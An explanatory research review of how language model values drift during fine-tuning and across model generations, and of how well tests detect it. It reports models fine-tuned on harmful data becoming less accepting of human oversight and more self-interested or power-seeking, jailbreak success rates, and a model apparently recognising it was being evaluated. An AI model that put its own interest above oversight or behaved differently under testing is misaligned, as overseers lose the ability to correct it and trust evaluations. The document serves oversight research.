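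Liu and colleagues also used internal activity to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups: attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. They chose the number four, so it isn't a count of the dimensions along which values drift. But the groups suggest where a test suite might have gaps. For example, a developer who mostly tests accuracy and professional conduct might learn little about stewardship, which includes the long-term welfare of society and consideration for third parties.

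### Holding a model close to its original

An overseer who can't name every value could instead penalise any change in the model's behaviour. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and legal questions. One of them, KL-regularised fine-tuning, adds a penalty when the model's answer probabilities differ from those of a frozen reference model.

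The researchers then asked questions about the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and measured how much probability the model gave to answers that fit these traits. None of the tasks involved the traits. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO clearly raised them in Llama-3.1-8B after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics. KL-regularised fine-tuning left them virtually unchanged at every amount of training tested. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) was equally stable, but it also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the KL result is cleaner evidence that staying close to the original model protects traits that nobody has targeted.

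KL regularisation did not protect every trait. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-regularised model and 8.5% of the time against the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless describe KL regularisation as slowing the growth in vulnerability as training continues. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with such requests. At larger training budgets, it made models more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the Dark Triad traits rose about as much under both methods. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable under all the methods. These results don't fit the view that a model's values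 all move together, since at least two kinds of safety moved separately.

A KL penalty is a restoring force only if the reference model stays the same. If each developer in a series holds its successor close to the successor's immediate predecessor, the penalty makes each error smaller, but nothing pulls the values back to where the series began. Holding every successor close to the first model would pull them back, but it would also restrict what successors could learn. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied single training runs, in which the first model and the immediate predecessor are the same.

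### When values shift during training

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers, then train it further on preferences between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

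The largest shifts came early in the first stage. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed neutrality and raised support by 0.15. The creators of these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. But 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, so the models largely picked up the stance of their data.

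This shift looks more like a pull toward the training data than an unbiased error. If developers used the same data for every generation, they would pull each successor toward the same stances. If each generation wrote the examples for the next, the data could drift along with the models. WildChat also made models more neutral across topics, so a test on immigration alone would have given some warning of a change on abortion or climate change.

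Preference training with standard datasets changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change "minimal", which slightly understates it, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style rather than values. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty, barely changed the same stance, but weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Overseers who test only before and after preference training could therefore miss the stage at which most of the change usually happens.

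### Released models

Comparisons of released models reflect everything developers do, including their corrections. Zhang and colleagues compared successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models on Schwartz's ten values, with the longest series running from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They report that in all three families, each generation's answers were more concentrated than the last's, while the centre of the answers kept moving.

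Spread measures how much one model's answers vary, whereas drift is movement of their centre. The centre can move just as far when the answers are concentrated, so concentration is not evidence of a restoring force. The trend also isn't uniform, since the same paper's figures show the spread rising from 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

The distance from the average human respondent roughly indicates how the centre moved. It was 1.08 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.95 for GPT-4o, 1.03 for GPT-4.1 and 0.97 for GPT-5, so the models did not move steadily away from people. But the random-walk argument is about distance from the first system's values, and a model's values can change a lot while staying the same distance from the human average.

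Models from different companies also have similar values. Most of the leading ones are closest to the same human type, which makes up about a tenth of survey respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Independent random walks would tend to separate, so this suggests that something pulls the models the same way. The cause could be similar training data, similar ideas about how an assistant should behave, or companies training on each other's outputs. The evidence for convergence is mixed, however. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a different questionnaire, based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on a few foundations such as care, fairness and loyalty. By that measure, models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable.

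The conflict may come from the questionnaires, the selection of models or the definition of difference. It also shows how much a conclusion about drift can depend on which values researchers measure. For example, neither questionnaire includes a question about how a system would treat its own successors.

Developers also change the architecture, data, training methods and intended behaviour between releases. A shift in values could therefore be a copying error, a deliberate choice or a side effect of making the model more capable, and we can't tell which from survey answers. A release is also not necessarily a handoff, because the new model may be based on little of the previous one.

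In any case, three generations per family are too few to distinguish a random walk from a strong pull. Under a random walk, the squared distance between models two generations apart should average twice that between neighbours, while a strong pull would make the two averages nearly equal. Three generations provide only one distance between models two generations apart. If drift has an effective dimension of about two, a single squared distance typically differs from its average by as much as the average itself, so the two patterns would be impossible to tell apart. A longer record would help. Kaplan notes that Naser (2026) traced moral values across released editions of 14 models, but that neither this study nor similar ones report how small a change they could detect.

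### How small a change a test can detect

Kaplan designed a test to answer that question. It has 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Each model takes the test twice, and any difference between its two sets of answers is noise, typically about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions.

A drift counts as detectable if the test would find it 80% of the time. For self-interest and oversight, detection required a change of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, it required 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation, not the automatic scorer, so a better scorer would help little. Halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

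A monitored dimension can become effectively unmonitored if a developer compares each model only with its predecessor. Suppose a 30-question test can detect a change of 3.2 points in self-interest, and each handoff shifts the true rate by about 0.5 points in a random direction. The developer would almost never notice a single shift, and would need about 1,200 questions to detect one reliably. But if the developer kept the first model's answers and compared every successor with those, the typical drift would reach 3.2 points after about 41 handoffs.

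An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment after harmful fine-tuning. The clearest shifts were in self-interest and acceptance of oversight, but the overall score did not change. This is further evidence against assuming that all values move together, although the run used few questions.

How the test was run made an even larger difference. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with various shares of harmful answers, then tested each version with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table gives the change in the rate of aligned answers about self-interest, relative to a version trained only on correct advice.

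| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 100% |

At a harmful share of 75%, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have found nothing, although the model had changed by 30 points with reasoning off. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so bad intentions weren't hidden in it. Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning on plain answers mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly, or that reasoning let the model's earlier safety training take effect. Like the owl preference that disappeared without a system prompt,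 this drift was visible in only one of the settings.

Measurements of even monitored dimensions are less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Two language models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, giving them an average of 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the other self-interest questions, so suspicion probably did not explain these results. But Kaplan also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Adding questions or improving the scorer would not prevent a model from recognising an evaluation.
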